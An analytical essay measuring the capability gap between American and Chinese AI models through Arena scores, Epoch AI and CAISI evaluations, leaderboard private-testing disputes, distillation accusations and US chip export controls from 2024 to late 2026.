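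The same problem affects HAI's figure for January 2024, an American lead of 9.26%, but that figure can be roughly converted into a share of votes. HAI doesn't print the two scores. If the Chinese model scored between 1,100 and 1,200, which fits the chart, the American model led by 102 to 111 points and would have won about 65% of votes. The fall from 65% to 53% in thirteen months is large and consistent with the benchmarks.

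### One model behind two findings

The chapter also highlights that open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones, with a gap of 1.70% in February 2025. This equals the gap between US and Chinese models because both were calculated from the same two scores, which the chapter's chart of individual companies lists as 1,385 for Google and 1,362 for DeepSeek. Google had both the best American model and the best closed model, and they were the same model. DeepSeek's model was likewise the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one. The 2026 edition identifies it as R1.

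The two gaps had different starting points. In January 2024 the lead of closed over open-weight models was 8.04%, smaller than the American lead over China, because the best open-weight model was not Chinese. The chart in the 2026 edition shows it as Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. By February 2025 a single release had set the end point for both trends, so the second finding does not independently confirm the first. (HAI's web summary, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), gives 1.70% only for open-weight models. Anyone citing it for China needs the full chapter.)

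The February gap also doesn't measure the gap in 2024, because DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025. The chapter's list of the top ten models on Arena that January doesn't yet include R1. The best Chinese model on it was DeepSeek-V3, in seventh place, behind only OpenAI and Google models.

### The same month with different scores

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI gives a smaller gap for February 2025. The best American model is now OpenAI's o1, with a score of 1,405, and DeepSeek-R1 has 1,400. HAI reports the difference as 0.4%. A 5-point lead gives o1 an expected win rate of 50.7% against DeepSeek-R1.

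| Month and edition | American score | Chinese score | Difference | HAI's percentage | American win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (2025 edition) | not printed | not printed | about 102 to 111 | 9.26% | about 65% |
| February 2025 (2025 edition) | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| February 2025 (2026 edition) | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |

A footnote in the 2026 edition says that its scores come from Arena's historical leaderboard with "Style Control On". Visitors tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, and this adjustment is meant to remove the effect of that preference from the scores. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) explains the method. For each vote, the calculation includes which two models competed and how their answers differed in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. It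 estimates how much each of these features wins votes by itself and leaves that effect out of the models' scores.

The calculation divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered much more than the other features. When the site introduced the adjustment in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

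The unadjusted scores reflect what visitors liked, including the formatting. The adjusted scores may be closer to the quality of the content, but Li and colleagues warn that length and quality can go together. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, so the adjustment could wrongly remove some of its credit.

The change from 23 points to 5 may not come from style alone, since HAI exported the new data a year later and doesn't give the exact day in February for each pair of scores. Scores from the two editions should not be combined into one series, because the difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores of 1,362 and 1,400 doesn't mean the model improved by 38 points. HAI also describes that month in three different ways in the 2026 edition, writing that DeepSeek trailed by 5 points, that it "briefly matched" the top American model, and that it surpassed the top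 American systems. The printed scores support at most a virtual tie.

### Private testing on Arena

An Arena score can be biased upward if a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Scores based on a limited number of votes are partly due to chance, and the highest of several scores is likely to have been raised by chance more than the others. Even if all the versions are identical, the highest score will on average be above their true level.

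Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that this kind of private testing was common among a few large companies. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

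To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by keeping the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that difference may have been real.

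The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from twenty, so neither figure is safe to use. Arena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive after release. It also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that every developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

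The programmer Simon Willison argued that Arena's first response avoided the main problem, which is that companies can discard poor results without anyone seeing them. New votes can correct the score of the version a company releases, but they don't show how many versions it rejected.

Developers can also train on the questions Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. It does show that developers can improve a model's performance on requests typical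 of Arena. Singh and colleagues found little benefit on other tasks.

These advantages probably favored the American models in the comparison with China. The companies that Singh and colleagues name as the main users of private testing (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon) are all American, and Google's model set the American score of 1,385. There is no evidence that Google chose that model by private testing. If it did, and gained the 11 points that Arena considers possible, subtracting them would reduce the lead over DeepSeek-R1 from 23 points to 12, and the expected win rate from 53% to 52%.

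## Testing the claim against later evidence

In February 2025, the best Chinese model was nearly level with the best American one in Arena votes. Several groups have since measured the gap in months instead of points, counting from when a US model reaches a level of capability to when the first Chinese model does. Their estimates for the leading Chinese models of 2026 range from about two to eight months.

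### The March 2026 Arena gap

In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI writes that the gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026, the best American model on Arena was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. A 39-point lead gives Claude an expected win rate of 56% against Dola. On the same adjusted scores, the American win rate was 51% in February 2025, so the gap grew between the two dates.

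The top American score rose from 1,405 to 1,503 in thirteen months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is about five months of progress, which seems too much to call the gap closed. Scores rise in jumps, so this estimate could easily be off by a month or two.

HAI also writes that the two countries "have traded places at the top of performance rankings multiple times since early 2025". Its one example is February 2025, when it says DeepSeek briefly surpassed the top American systems, but the scores it prints for that month put DeepSeek-R1 five points behind. According to AI Code to Success, in *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, DeepSeek-R1 entered Arena's rankings in January 2025 (misprinted as 2024) in third place overall, and tied for first with OpenAI's o1 once Arena adjusted for style. Five months later, an automated copy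 of the leaderboard, Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), had a Google model first with 1,477 and DeepSeek joint third with 1,424, a gap equivalent to a 58% win rate for Google. A Chinese model may have led for some days, but these records support only one shared first place.

The chapter's list of leading companies, by contrast, makes the gap look too large. It includes Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) but leaves out ByteDance, so a reader who compares companies will find a gap of 54 points instead of 39.

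### Epoch AI's estimate of seven months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates benchmark difficulty and AI model capability together, so the index can compare AI models tested on different benchmarks. By this measure, Epoch AI found that US developers had made every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

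Measurements on other scales suggest that Chinese models lagged substantially when the 2025 AI Index described near parity. At the end of 2024, the best Chinese model on Arena was DeepSeek-V3. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis, matches DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released 9.8 months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 cut the lag sharply a month later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 just over four months (130 days) behind on a related index.

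Many of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, but a strong closed Chinese model would go unnoticed. Leaving out closed Chinese models would have made little difference in the first half of 2026. Dola-Seed scored 10 points higher on Arena than the Chinese model GLM-5, which HAI lists as the best open-weight model there, with 1,454. Dola-Seed must therefore have been closed, but a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51%. On Epoch AI's scale, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in April 2026, slightly below the 151.6 of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

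### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

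| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
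| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing. The mathematics is the same as Arena's, with tasks in place of rival models. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

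DeepSeek V4 is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and trails by 33 to 39 points on the other three. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains. The three benchmarks with large gaps carry half of the total weight, because two are the only ones listed for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, and the third, PortBench, counts for half of software engineering. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would produce a shorter estimated lag.

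In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI's evaluation had two advantages over DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it included questions that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

CAISI is not neutral, though. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and in an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI described itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It built PortBench and had not yet published a full description, so outsiders could not check whether the tasks or the scoring favored American models. It also ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 and estimated the rest of the score.

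Some details make CAISI's evaluation more credible. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond. It also reported that V4 cost less to use than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The large gap on PortBench also appears on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions come from a separate organization, the ARC Prize Foundation. The finding that V4 trails on unfamiliar tasks therefore doesn't depend on trusting PortBench, although the exact figure of eight months depends on CAISI's choices.

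In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag of about six months. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The two results don't establish that China gained two months, because the July benchmarks no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest Chinese model in the most recent comparisons. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

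The 93 days are the current age of the American model that China's best model now equals. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Even that overstates the gap between the countries, because customers could already use the model over the internet. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) dates the online release to 23 October, which makes the lag 52 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, so China was about three months ahead among models that anyone can download.

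The gap in points grew quickly after Kimi's launch, so any figure for it should include the exact date. At launch, Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Most of that change probably came from new American models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which appeared in November.

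In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a longer lag. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Other testers found shorter lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older, so by its tests GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. A lagging model can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

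### Why the measures disagree

| Chinese model | Measure | Time lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
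| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | about 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 1.7 |

The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by almost six months, partly because a small change in a model's score can shift the release date of the matching American model by months. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi. If Kimi had scored 150.0, the match would have been GPT-5 and the lag more than eight months. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the data are consistent with either lag.

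Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, open-weight models were behind by four months on average, or by 8 points. It compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same jumps explain how both figures can be right. The best American score hardly moved between August and November 2025 and then rose quickly, so a Chinese model that had just passed the plateau was only a few months behind in time but many points behind the current leader.

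The choice of tasks matters at least as much. A visitor to Arena may ask for an email or an explanation, which many models write well, and then vote for whichever of two adequate answers they prefer. CAISI's harder tests measure whether a model can complete a task at all. Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 39 points on Arena in March, but it led DeepSeek V4 by 199 points in CAISI's tests, on a scale that uses the same formula.

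The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This pattern could come from training on leaked questions, tuning models to well-known kinds of task, or private benchmarks tending to be harder. With about 110 data points, the comparison can't separate these causes, but it makes CAISI's eight-month figure look less like an artifact of one government's tests.

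None of these measures dates an American model from when its developer first had it working. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 appears to be the first Chinese model to pass o3 on Epoch AI's scores, in January 2026. That was nine months after o3's release and thirteen after its announcement, although the released version differed from the announced one. Chinese developers may also hold back models, so counting from when models first worked could lengthen or shorten the lag. It would probably lengthen it, because the American companies have more computing capacity to train models they don't release.

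### How Chinese developers stayed close with less compute

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, and that GPT-5 took about 16 times as many. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference is too large to be due to error alone. GPT-5 scored five points higher and came out three months earlier.

Better methods explain some of this. DeepSeek-R1 scored far above the original GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute, and American developers made similar gains. Seven months after R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got almost the same score with about as much compute. Catching up also takes fewer resources than leading, since a developer who knows that an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments.

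Another explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A distilled model looks efficient partly because its training compute doesn't include the compute used to create the stronger model. Compute figures therefore don't show whether a model's efficiency came from a better method or from distillation.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation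 the main reason the gap narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. 佘 (2026), in the Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports the company's answer that its previous model, Kimi K3, improved because of original changes to its architecture, such as a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another. The column adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation, and calls this a direct counterexample. The evidence is weaker than that, because Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defenses improved or found ways around them, and a company can both redesign its architecture and distill. But the American case has a similar weakness, since either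 distillation or competent imitation of published ideas would produce a short lag. That case would be stronger if the lag had clearly lengthened while the defenses held, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 52 days is evidence against that.

Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad, which makes any national total harder to interpret. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. They count chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese customer doesn't add to China's share. Capacity inside China is limited. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The national shares imply a smaller gap, with China adding about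 14% as much capacity as the United States.

### What R1 implied about export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Investors reconsidered how much computing power was worth, and American technology stocks briefly lost more than a trillion dollars.

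Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that it had bought many of its chips before the rules covered them. Amodei runs a competitor and wanted stricter controls, but the point about timing doesn't depend on his motives. A ban on new chips takes years to have much effect, because the old ones keep working and the demand for compute keeps growing.

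Chinese developers have remained months behind for almost two years, which doesn't fit the strongest claims of either side. The controls didn't stop them from following closely, and R1 didn't show that compute had stopped mattering. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls, and no benchmark can measure it.

A new rule may provide a better test. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until then, a Chinese developer could use Nvidia chips overseas without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that forecast is right, Moonshot relied heavily on renting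 chips abroad to keep up. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule took effect, so the lags measured so far can't show the rule's effect.
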